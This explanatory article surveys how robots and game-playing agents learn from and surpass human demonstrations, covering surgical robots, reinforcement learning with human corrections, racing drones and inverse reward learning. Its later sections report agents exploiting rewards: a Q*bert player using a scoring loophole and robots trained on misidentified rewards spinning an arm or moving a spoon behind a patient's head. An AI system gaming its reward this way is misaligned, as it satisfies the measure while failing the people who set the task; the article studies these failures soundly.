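Unlike the 2010 robot, this one could see the thread. Without the wrist cameras, it tied the knot in only 4 of 20 attempts. In training, the researchers placed the strings at random within a marked area, but in the tests they always put them in the centre, where the recordings probably covered the surroundings best. The 18 successes are therefore weaker evidence of how well the robot would handle strings near the edge.

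The robot also passed the needle in all nine attempts when pork, which it had not seen in training, replaced the rubber background. Although its success rate stayed at 100 per cent, Kim and colleagues noted that its movements were much poorer and its grip on the needle less accurate.

The researchers compared the robot with other versions of itself, and did not claim that it was better than a surgeon or the person who taught it. There is little reason to expect a robot trained by behavioural cloning to be better, especially when all 500 knots reflect the same person's habits.

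### Eight gallbladders

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the next version, SRT-H, on part of a cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder, using pig organs outside the body. The robot completed its part of the procedure without human intervention on all eight gallbladders, none of which it had encountered in training.

The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) lists about 18,000 training demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders, 36 times as many demonstrations as the earlier robot had for its knot. The robot had to clip and cut the tubes attached to the gallbladder, a long series of steps that all have to succeed. A robot that succeeded 95 per cent of the time at each step of a ten-step procedure would complete the whole procedure only about 60 per cent of the time.

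The team responded by teaching the robot to recover from mistakes. SRT-H has two networks. The upper one processes images of the scene and outputs a short instruction in words, which may be the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower one turns the instruction into movement. To train the corrections, the person collecting the data deliberately made mistakes with the robot, such as missing a grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover.

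The recovery demonstrations cover situations, such as a missed grasp, that skilled demonstrators would otherwise leave out because they rarely get into them. In one of the team's videos, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the upper network corrects it so that it clips only one.

The success rate does not distinguish a clean run from one with several such corrections. Eight organs are also too few to establish high reliability, since a robot that failed on 31 per cent of gallbladders would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing eight in a row. An organ on a bench also does not bleed or move with breathing. The team added red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well although it had not been trained on dyed tissue.

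### What the press reported

Press reports on SRT-H mostly claimed that the robot had equalled surgeons. Danford (2025), in *Robot performs autonomous cholecystectomy using video training, voice feedback*, cited a Johns Hopkins announcement and described "expert-level precision" in "a lengthy phase" of gallbladder removal. The second phrase makes clear that the robot did only part of the operation. New Atlas described a "complete gallbladder removal" and said that the robot had operated on a realistic human-like model, but the team's own account describes clipping and cutting on pig organs.

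Electronics360, a trade publication, reported that SRT-H could perform gallbladder surgery with "100% accuracy". The figure means that the robot finished its steps on all eight gallbladders, and does not measure how precisely it placed the clips. The article also said that the robot took longer than a human surgeon and that its results were comparable to a veteran's.

To show that SRT-H outperforms surgeons, a study would need to measure the finished work of the robot and several surgeons on similar organs, for instance how far each clip lay from its ideal position. It would also need judges who did not know whose work they were assessing. Speed does not support the claim, and the eight successes would support it only if surgeons sometimes failed on the same kind of isolated organ.

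Some reports also misdescribed how the robots were taught. According to Heise's *Surgical robot learns from videos to perform surgical procedures*, the first robot was trained on hundreds of videos of operations on humans. Kim and colleagues used videos of a single user working on practice materials, and they recorded the instruments' movements as well as the images. They only suggested that hospitals' recordings might be useful in future. Electronics360 similarly wrote that SRT-H learned by "watching videos" of surgeons operating on pig cadavers.

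A robot trained by one person in a laboratory lacks two advantages of learning from recordings of thousands of operations by many surgeons. Some of the surgeons' differing habits might cancel out, and the recordings would include rare complications that no one had staged.

### Living animals and human colleagues

Robots have also operated autonomously on living animals, as in work by Saeidi and others, published in 2022, in which a robot joined two sections of a pig's intestine. Kim and colleagues cited this work as an example of a system engineered for one task, and contrasted it with their own approach of learning from demonstrations. They argued that task-specific systems can perform a difficult procedure well but do not usually transfer to other tasks or to changed conditions.

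Some newer research has robots assist surgeons instead of replacing them. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to follow a suture, an assistant's job of grabbing the thread at every stitch, pulling it and letting it go at the right moment. They trained four kinds of network on 160 teleoperated demonstrations. The best, which was pretrained on large collections of images and text, needed fewer demonstrations and coped better with changes in the background.

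In a live trial, a surgeon sewing with the robot's help completed the stitch 92 per cent of the time. A human assistant's rate on the same task would show whether that is good, though even a slower or clumsier robot could be useful if it freed a person for other work. Wang and colleagues named depth perception and gripper design as the main things to improve before clinical use.

Researchers are still working out how to train robots on videos of real surgery. *SurgVIL* (2026) calls collecting enough data a central bottleneck for robots that learn surgery, and uses openly available videos of operations to help a robot handle new situations. These videos show what the instruments did but lack the commands that moved them, which an ordinary demonstration also records.

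## Robots that improve by practice after, or without, demonstrations

The surgical robot that learned to tie knots by behavioural cloning never attempted a knot during training, so it could not learn from its own successes and failures. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task and receives a signal of success or failure, and a program then raises the probability of the choices that led to success.

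Demonstrations give a robot a starting point for practice. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never push a memory card into its slot, so it has almost no successes to learn from.

The 2010 knot-tying robot and the helicopter also learned from their own runs, but only to follow a fixed target more closely. A robot that learns from a success signal can depart from what people showed it.

### What the signal adds

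Suppose a person has two ways of plugging in a connector (the numbers here are invented). Nine times out of ten she pushes it straight in, which works 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise she tilts it first, which works 95 per cent of the time. She has never counted how often each way works, so she doesn't know that tilting is better.

A perfect clone succeeds as often as she does, in 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 95 = 63.5 per cent of attempts. A program that always picks her most frequent action succeeds in only 60 per cent, because here her usual method is the less successful one.

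The clone then practises, and after each round of attempts the researchers discard the failures and train a new clone on the successes. Tilting succeeds more often, so its share of the training data grows with each round.

| Rounds of practice | Attempts that use tilting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 64% |
| 1 | 15% | 65% |
| 5 | 53% | 78% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% |

Recordings of successful demonstrations show how often the demonstrator uses each method, but not how often each method works. Researchers could learn some of this by keeping and labelling the demonstrator's failed attempts, but these wouldn't include the robot's own mistakes, which may be different.

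A robot cannot learn through practice to tilt a connector if the demonstrator never tilts it and the robot never varies its movements enough to try. Practice also improves only what the reward measures, so a robot rewarded only for connecting the plug may scratch the socket.

### One to six hours of practice

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system used to train robot arms at Berkeley on tasks that included building a computer, a shelf and part of a car dashboard. For each task, a person first steered the robot with a SpaceMouse, a three-dimensional computer mouse, to produce examples of success and failure. A program trained on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure learned to tell whether the task was complete, and was right at least 95 per cent of the time.

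The person then gave 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot began to practise. It received one point when the program detected success and nothing otherwise. The person watched and took over when the robot got stuck or seemed likely to go wrong, often at first and less often as it improved. The learning program drew half of each training batch from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's practice.

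The robot also learned to work faster because the researchers discounted later rewards, an incentive that behavioural cloning lacks. In the memory-card task, the one-point reward for success lost 3 per cent of its value with each step, and the robot took ten steps a second. A success after 8.3 seconds was therefore worth about 0.08 points (0.97⁸³), while a success after 4.8 seconds was worth about 0.23 (0.97⁴⁸).

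To measure what practice contributed, the researchers trained an imitator with the same number of demonstrations and attempts, and aimed to give it a similar number of corrections. It learned to copy the corrections but did not use the success signal. For the last two tasks in the table below, where corrections were impractical, the imitator learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations instead. They tested each robot 100 times per task.

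| Task | Practice | Success: imitator | Success: after practice | Time: imitator | Time: after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting the top of a shelf | 1 h | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fitting a dashboard panel | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
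| Fitting a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | not given | not given |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

Across all the tasks, the imitator averaged a 49.7 per cent success rate and a time of 9.6 seconds, while the robot that had practised averaged 100 per cent and 5.4 seconds. Since both had similar human help, this is strong evidence that practice with a success signal made the difference. Flipping is a particularly clear case, because raising the number of demonstrations from 20 to 200 barely changed the imitator's success rate, which went from 47 to 46 per cent.

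However, when Luo and colleagues had the robot practise three of the tasks without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations and practice but no corrections, it flipped the object every time, inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of trials, and never fitted the dashboard panel. Adding corrections raised the success rate for the memory card and the dashboard panel to 100 per cent, even with far fewer demonstrations.

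The robots also learned to recover when something went wrong. When the dashboard panel jammed, the arms lifted it clear and tried again, and when someone forced a gripper open, the robot picked the part up again. The researchers showed such recoveries on video but did not count how often the attempts succeeded.

### "Super-human" without a human time

Luo and colleagues claim "super-human cycle times on almost all of the tasks", but they report no times for people, and their tables compare robots only with other robots. Being faster than a robot that imitates a person doesn't mean being faster than the person, because the imitator can hesitate or need several tries and so take longer than the person did. The closest figure to a human time in the paper is an assumed 10 seconds or so per trajectory, which they used to estimate how much data they needed for the success detector.

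As with the 2010 knot-tying robot, the claim may be true of people using an awkward interface, here a SpaceMouse, but is much less likely to be true of people using their hands.

The conditions were also narrow. The starting position varied by 4 centimetres in each direction and 6 degrees of rotation in the memory card task, and did not vary in the task of passing an object between arms. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the robots in less orderly surroundings. Each task required training from scratch.

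### Practising laundry and espresso

The company Physical Intelligence applied practice to longer jobs. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. They trained it first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and types of robot, then on demonstrations of the job it would practise.

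During practice, people labelled each attempt as a success or failure. In the scoring system, every time step costs one point and a failure costs a large number of points, so the best score comes from finishing quickly. A second network learned to predict the rest of the score from any moment in an attempt. The researchers used its predictions to calculate whether a stretch of movement had turned out better than expected:

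advantage = score over the next 50 steps + predicted score after them − predicted score before them

Suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take 1,000 more steps, a score of −1,000. Fifty steps later, it predicts 920 more. The advantage is −50 − 920 + 1,000 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the prediction. If the robot had dropped a sleeve and the new prediction were 1,100 steps, the advantage would be −150.

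The model then trained on all the movements, good and bad, each with a label for whether its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot worked, the researchers gave the model the "positive" label so that it produced the kind of movement that had gone better than expected. They usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they raised the threshold so that about 10 per cent did.

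Human corrections were always labelled positive, whatever the second network predicted. This reintroduces some of the teacher's errors, because a clumsy habit shared by all the corrections gets the same label as a good movement. The researchers recognised that even experts do not correct robots consistently, and that corrections do little to improve overall speed. They used corrections mainly to deal with large mistakes.

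| Job | Practice | Completed jobs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Up by 50% |
| Varied laundry | 450 attempts, and 287 with corrections | More than doubled |
| Double espresso | 414 attempts, and 429 with corrections | More than doubled |
| Cardboard boxes | Two rounds of 600 attempts, and 360 with corrections | Doubled, after falling in the first round |

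The baseline is the same model before practice, whose training had already used the advantage labels and so was not pure imitation. Practice also roughly halved the failure rate for varied laundry and espresso. The final success rate was 90 per cent or more on every job except varied laundry.

Most of the improvement in making espresso must have come from speed. If failures fell from 20 to 10 per cent, successes rose from 80 to 90 per cent, which alone would increase drinks per hour by only an eighth.

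In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier version often failed. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The main text describes this as learning without corrections, but an appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned by itself.

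Amin and colleagues do not report how many demonstrations each job had or how many hours the robots practiced. A round of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts would have taken about 17 hours, or roughly four hours on each of the four robots, if every attempt had lasted the full 200 seconds allowed.

They do not report times for people either. They name speed "beyond the level of human teleoperation" as a goal, and say in an appendix that the robot's speed on T-shirts and shorts came to "closely resemble the expert data collector". This suggests that the robot was about as fast as one person steering a robot on the easiest laundry task. The robot also depended on people to label its attempts, reset the scene and correct mistakes. It found new methods mostly through chance variation and human corrections, so it might never discover a much better way of folding if that way was very different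 from anything it had seen.

Newer work tries to get more from the same kind of human help. The method in *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 successful demonstrations per task and adds SpaceMouse corrections during practice. The paper compares it with HIL-SERL and two other methods on five real tasks, some with soft objects. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises methods of this type for making the robot learn the whole task by reinforcement learning and for not explicitly dealing with changes in what the cameras see.

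### A racing drone with no demonstrator

Drone racing offers a direct comparison with people. Pilots wear headsets showing the view from a camera on the drone, and steer it through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres per hour. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions.

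Swift's controller learned without demonstrations, by practising in a simulator that rewarded it for moving towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view. The researchers then flew the real drone round the track, measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulation, and added these differences to the simulator for further training. Unlike the Stanford helicopter, Swift had no path to follow. The researchers found that racing methods with precomputed paths were particularly sensitive to errors in sensing and in predicting the drone's motion.

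Swift still depended on human knowledge. The researchers chose the rewards, built the simulator and supplied a map of the gates.

Each race was three laps of a 75-metre, seven-gate course that a professional pilot had designed. The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the pilots had a week to practise.

| Opponent | Title | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 5 of 9 |
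| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP International Open World Cup champion | 4 of 7 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss national champion | 6 of 9 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races, but an evenly matched drone would win 15 or more about one time in five, so the win count alone does not settle whether Swift was better. The evidence that it was faster is stronger. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than any pilot's, and it lost only two of its ten lost races because it was slower. It lost four by hitting a gate and four by colliding with the other drone.

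Some conditions favoured Swift and others favoured the pilots:

| Condition | Swift | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between sensing and acting | 40 milliseconds | 220 milliseconds on average |
| Sense of acceleration | Sensor on the drone | None, since they were on the ground |
| Camera images per second | 30 | 120 |
| After a crash | Not trained to recover | Could continue if the drone still flew |
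| Changes in lighting | Could cause failure | Little difficulty |

On average, Swift left the starting podium 120 milliseconds before the pilots, so some of its lead came from faster reactions rather than a better route. It also flew tighter turns. In the split-S, a descending half-loop through two gates, the pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift's training took account of later gates, while people plan only about one gate ahead.

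### What a race can establish

A race gives people a reason to do their best, but recording a demonstration often does not. During practice, the drone pilots chose on each lap whether to push for speed, so their times were slower on average and more varied than Swift's. Comparing only those averages would have made Swift's lead over the champions look larger than it was.

A race also has an objective winner, whereas the helicopter's own pilot judged its aerobatics. Racing tests reliability as well as speed, because a drone that flies fast laps but hits a gate usually loses. Since the opponents were champions, beating them is better evidence about the limits of human ability than beating a single laboratory operator.

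However, race results depend on more than flying skill. The pilots could slow down when they had a safe lead, but Swift flew the same way whether it was ahead or behind. Opponents can also get in each other's way. A time trial on an empty track isolates speed better, if the pilots are trying to be fast.

### Abu Dhabi, 2025 and 2026

Swift raced on its developers' own track, but in 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, flying with a system called MonoRace, raced at an outside event, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League's drone competition. According to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, MonoRace defeated the other autonomous teams and recorded faster times than three former human world champions. It flew two laps of an 11-gate course in 16.56 seconds. Like Swift, it had learned by trial and error in simulation, over what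 one of its developers called "millions of tries".

Techno-Science's *At 100 km/h, an autonomous FPV drone beats human champions* describes the races against the former champions as knockouts. A knockout can be won in very few races, so winning one is weaker evidence of consistent superiority than winning a long series. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* called the drone's victory the first by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international competition. The Delft team published the technical details in October 2026, after a human had won the next contest.

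That contest took place in January 2026, between the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim and a drone from TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, reports that Kim narrowly won a best-of-nine final. TII Racing had set the championship's fastest lap, at 12.032 seconds. Both the pilot and the autonomous team were different from those in the 2025 contest.

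Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that Kim often let the autonomous drone take an early lead and flew careful lines behind it. With the score at four races each, the drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover. Kim said the other drone's turbulence and the sight of it in front of his camera had made him nervous. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute, said turbulence and unfamiliar lighting could also disrupt the autonomous drone. In her view, the difference was that Kim had crashed during the contest and kept flying, which her team's drone could not do.

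## Algorithms that infer the demonstrator's goal and aim past the demonstrations

The racing drones and the robots that practised got better by pursuing a score that people had supplied, such as progress towards the next gate or a label of success. For many tasks, nobody can write down a good score. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour a sensible choice. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) deals with "observed, optimal behavior", but human demonstrations are seldom optimal. Any set of demonstrations also fits many reward functions, including one that gives zero to everything and so makes all behaviour equally good.

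### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without the exact reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, it might be:

reward = w₁ × speed + w₂ × safety

The weights w₁ and w₂ are unknown, but the program can measure the demonstrator's average speed and safety. If it finds a way of driving with the same averages, it earns the same average reward as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are. This approach is called feature matching. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm might never recover the demonstrator's reward function, and claimed only that the algorithm's performance would be close to the demonstrator's.

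*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) points out that feature matching guarantees that a learner will do almost as well as the expert, but also prevents it from doing much better. A program that matches a driver who hits other cars will hit them just as often.

### A game against the worst possible weights

Syed and Schapire removed this ceiling by adding one piece of knowledge, namely whether more of each feature is good or bad. They treated learning as a game in which the learner picks a way of behaving, and an imaginary opponent then picks the weights that make the learner look worst in comparison with the demonstrator. The learner looks for the behaviour that achieves:

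v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E]

Here ψ is the learner's behaviour, which may be a random choice among several policies (rules for choosing actions). The vector μ(ψ) holds the learner's average total for each feature, and μ_E holds the demonstrator's. The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose a demonstrator scores 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for safety, and the program can drive in two other styles:

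| Style | Speed | Safety | Gain in speed | Gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Careful | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Coin toss between the two | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

If the program always drives fast, the opponent puts all the weight on safety and the program loses by 0.2. If it always drives carefully, the opponent puts all the weight on speed and the program again loses by 0.2. If it tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the two, it gains 0.1 whatever the weights are, so v* is 0.1.

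Syed and Schapire proved that, with enough demonstrations, the learner's score is at least the demonstrator's score plus a margin v*, minus a small error. The margin is never negative, because the learner could always match the demonstrator.

The proof requires knowing whether each feature is good or bad. If researchers are unsure whether speed is good, they can include both speed and slowness as features. No style can improve on the demonstrator in both, so v* falls to zero and the proof guarantees only that the learner does no worse than the demonstrator.

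The method was tested in a simulation of a three-lane highway. One demonstrator drove at top speed and did not care about collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Demonstrator | Measure | Demonstrator | Feature matching | Game method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Speed | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Fast | Collisions per second | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Speed | Slow | Slow | Medium |
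| Bad | Collisions per second | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |

The program also learned to drive without demonstrations, by maximising its score under the worst possible weights. It drove at medium speed without collisions, just as it had after learning from the bad driver. Its improvement on the bad driver therefore came from what the researchers had told it about speed, collisions and leaving the road. The Stanford team's advice about flips played a similar role when they inferred a trajectory from several flights.

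### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Listing features and their directions is hard when the program's only input is camera images or a video game screen. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which instead uses a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best.

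If a driver's five attempts at parking end between 20 and 40 centimetres from the kerb, a reward that rises as the distance falls explains why the closest attempt ranks above the others. That reward is highest right beside the kerb, where none of the attempts ended, so a program that maximises it can park better than the driver did.

In T-REX, a neural network gives a reward r(s) to each state s. Adding up the rewards over a whole demonstration i gives its total, R(i). The network's probability that demonstration j is better than demonstration i is:

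P(j better than i) = exp R(j) / [exp R(i) + exp R(j)]

Training adjusts the network to minimise the following loss, where the sum covers all pairs in which j ranks above i:

loss = − sum of log P(j better than i)

If the better demonstration has a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 2, the probability is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the totals are reversed, the probability falls to 0.27 and the pair adds 1.31. Training moves the network away from giving every state zero, which would assign each pair a probability of 0.5. Once the network is trained, a reinforcement learning program practises the task with r as its reward.

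For most of the Atari video games they tested, Brown and colleagues generated 12 demonstrations using versions of a game-playing program saved at different stages of its training. They ranked the demonstrations by their true scores, then trained the reward network on 6,000 pairs of short clips, hiding the score display so that the network could not read it. The ranking contained only 66 comparisons, one for each pair of demonstrations.

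### Making the ranking automatically

People may find it tedious to rank demonstrations, and a set of similar quality may be hard to rank at all. In a second paper, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, had a program create the ranking. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

1. Train a behavioural clone on the unranked demonstrations.
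2. Run the clone with different amounts of noise. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and practise with that reward.

The researchers assumed that the cloned policy was better than random and that adding more noise made it worse. Tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games supported this on average. Anything more common in the noisier runs therefore probably lowers the score, and anything equally common at all noise levels probably doesn't affect it.

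However, the least noisy runs also copy the demonstrator's habits most closely, so the ranking may favor an error common to all the demonstrations, such as always turning the wheel late. D-REX can remove such an error only if the learned reward captures the purpose of parking well enough for the controller to find a better way to turn through practice.

### Scores in 2019

The table gives the scores from both papers. The two methods had different demonstrations, so their scores are not directly comparable.

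| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

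T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven games and for both simulated robots. These were strong results for 2019, when the leading imitation methods the researchers tested usually did worse than the average demonstration. But each figure comes from the best of three training runs, which favours the learner.

The demonstrators were also weak. Seaquest demonstrations used to train another, earlier system scored as high as 101,120, so T-REX's score of 747 was better than its own demonstrator's but far below good play. The huge gains in Q*bert came from unusual tactics. T-REX's player repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown, and D-REX's player exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

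Brown and colleagues also tried T-REX with demonstrations by human novices, again ranked by true score:

| Game | Best novice | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

The failures were in games like Hero, where the player explores a maze and pursues several objectives at once. In the successes, the program did outperform the recordings of its human teachers, but this is little evidence of how it compares with skilled players.

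In another test, paid online workers ranked the original machine demonstrations from pairs of videos. The majority choice was correct for 59 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, although it scored almost nothing in Enduro, where the rankings were least accurate. The learner can therefore tolerate a fair number of ranking errors if they differ from pair to pair.

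*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) uses a record of who gave each demonstration instead of a ranking. The program estimates how skilled each person is in each kind of situation while it learns what to do. It treats an unskilled person's actions as a mixture of the best action and random ones, and gives more weight to people who seem reliable. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues report that the learned policy can outperform the best demonstrator because it can combine different people's strengths, such as one person's skill at washing dishes and another's at vacuuming. Because the model treats errors as random, it cannot recognise a mistake that everyone makes.

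### When D-REX's theorem guarantees an improvement

Brown and colleagues proved a condition under which a learner must outperform its demonstrations. As in feature matching, they described the inferred reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to no more than 1. The learner is certain to score higher than the average demonstration on the true reward if:

best possible score − demonstrator's score > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

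Each score is a sum of rewards, discounted by a factor of γ per step. The term ε is the largest error in the inferred reward for any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the best possible policy's total and the learner's on any single feature.

The proof shows that the learner's score falls short of the best possible score by at most the right-hand side. If the demonstrator's score falls short by more than that, the learner must outperform the demonstrator. The error ε counts twice because the inferred reward may be too low for the best policy and too high for the learner's. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the error over all future steps.

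Suppose γ is 0.99, the best possible score is 80 and the demonstrator scores 70. If the inferred reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the last term is 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2, and the guarantee holds as long as ε_Φ is below 8. If the reward is wrong by 0.05 in even one state, the last term is 10 and the guarantee fails. The learner might still outperform the demonstrator, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

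The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is poor, because there is more room for improvement, and impossible to meet when the demonstrator is perfect. But poor demonstrations may also cover fewer of the states that matter, which makes ε larger. Checking the condition on a real task requires knowing the true reward, so researchers can use it to explain when improvement is possible but not to show that a particular robot outperforms its demonstrator.

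According to the same paper, rankings help because, under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison between two runs rules out about half of the remaining candidate rewards. Seven comparisons therefore leave less than 1 per cent of the original candidates. Real comparisons are less informative when the runs differ in similar ways. For instance, if every successful run approaches a target from the left, ranking those runs doesn't show what to do on the right.

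### Beating the demonstrations one by one

Shah and colleagues abandoned the attempt to infer a single reward in their 2025 work on focused satisficing. Their program compares itself with each demonstration on several costs, such as a spacecraft's distance from the landing pad and the speed at which it rotates. For each cost, it calculates:

penalty = max(0, α × (learner's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1)

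The penalty disappears only when the learner's cost is at least 1/α lower than the demonstration's, or 0.5 lower when α is 2. Reinforcement learning reduces the sum of these penalties across demonstrations. A demonstration that ends in a crash is easy to beat, so it soon stops affecting the training, and further improvement comes from the better demonstrations.

A learner that is at least as good as a demonstration on every cost is acceptable to the demonstrator, however the demonstrator weighs those costs. Syed and Schapire's guarantee is about the average demonstration, whereas this one applies to each demonstration separately. Shah and colleagues also proved a bound for new demonstrations, under some technical conditions. If 30 of 100 demonstrations still affect training at the end, the learner should, on average, be at least as good on every cost as about 70 per cent of new ones. Like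 Syed and Schapire, they usually relied on researchers to choose the features and say whether higher or lower values are better, though one version learned its own features from preferences.

With machine demonstrations, the version that practised in the simulator beat the average demonstration on all five tasks, but the best one on only two. The researchers then asked people who were not experts to land a simulated spacecraft with a video game controller. The table gives the average score on a measure that the learners did not see:

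| Who or what landed the spacecraft | Average score |
|---|---|
| People | 173 |
| Focused satisficing, with practice on whole landings | 193 |
| Four other versions of focused satisficing | −487 to 6 |
| Behavioural cloning | −75 |
| T-REX | −569 |
| T-REX with hand-chosen features | −310 |

The successful version was also much more consistent than the people, with a standard deviation of 5 compared with their 118. But it was the only one of five versions to beat their average, and the best human landing scored 303. This is evidence that a program can outperform a novice's typical attempt, but not that it can outperform a novice's best. T-REX's failure is surprising because it had succeeded with human demonstrations of video games, although researchers may not get the best performance out of a rival method.

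### The wrong reason for success

Any method that infers a reward from behaviour may reward something that merely accompanied success. In the parking example, a reward for being close to the kerb and a reward for being further to the right rank all five attempts in the same order, so both fit equally well. But a program that maximises the second will drive onto the pavement.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that this happens even with plenty of data. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To produce runs of varying quality, they added noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX adds noise to a clone. They ranked the runs by the true reward and trained a network on 52,326 comparisons, using the same kind of loss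 as T-REX.

| Task | Correct rankings of new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards ranked new runs of the same kind almost perfectly, but robots trained with those rewards behaved very poorly. The feeding robot learned to move the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the training runs had approached the mouth from the front, so the network rewarded movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it rapidly, because fast movement was slightly correlated with high rewards in its training runs.

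These failures came from the learned reward, not from poor practice. The reward gave the spinning arm an average total of 45.0, but only 3.4 to a policy that usually reached the target. Reinforcement learning had found the behaviour the reward favoured, in states unlike the training runs, where the reward was badly wrong. D-REX's theorem allows for such errors by using the largest error over all states, but a test on runs like those used in training cannot measure that maximum.

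The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that better demonstrations would solve the problem, because the runs came from an expert policy and the rankings were correct. When Tien and colleagues added realistic errors to the rankings, performance fell sharply while accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Some networks with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent.

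Missing information did similar harm. When the network could not observe the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent. A robot trained on the true reward also could not observe the food, but it succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Observing the food was therefore necessary for learning the goal but not for carrying out the task.

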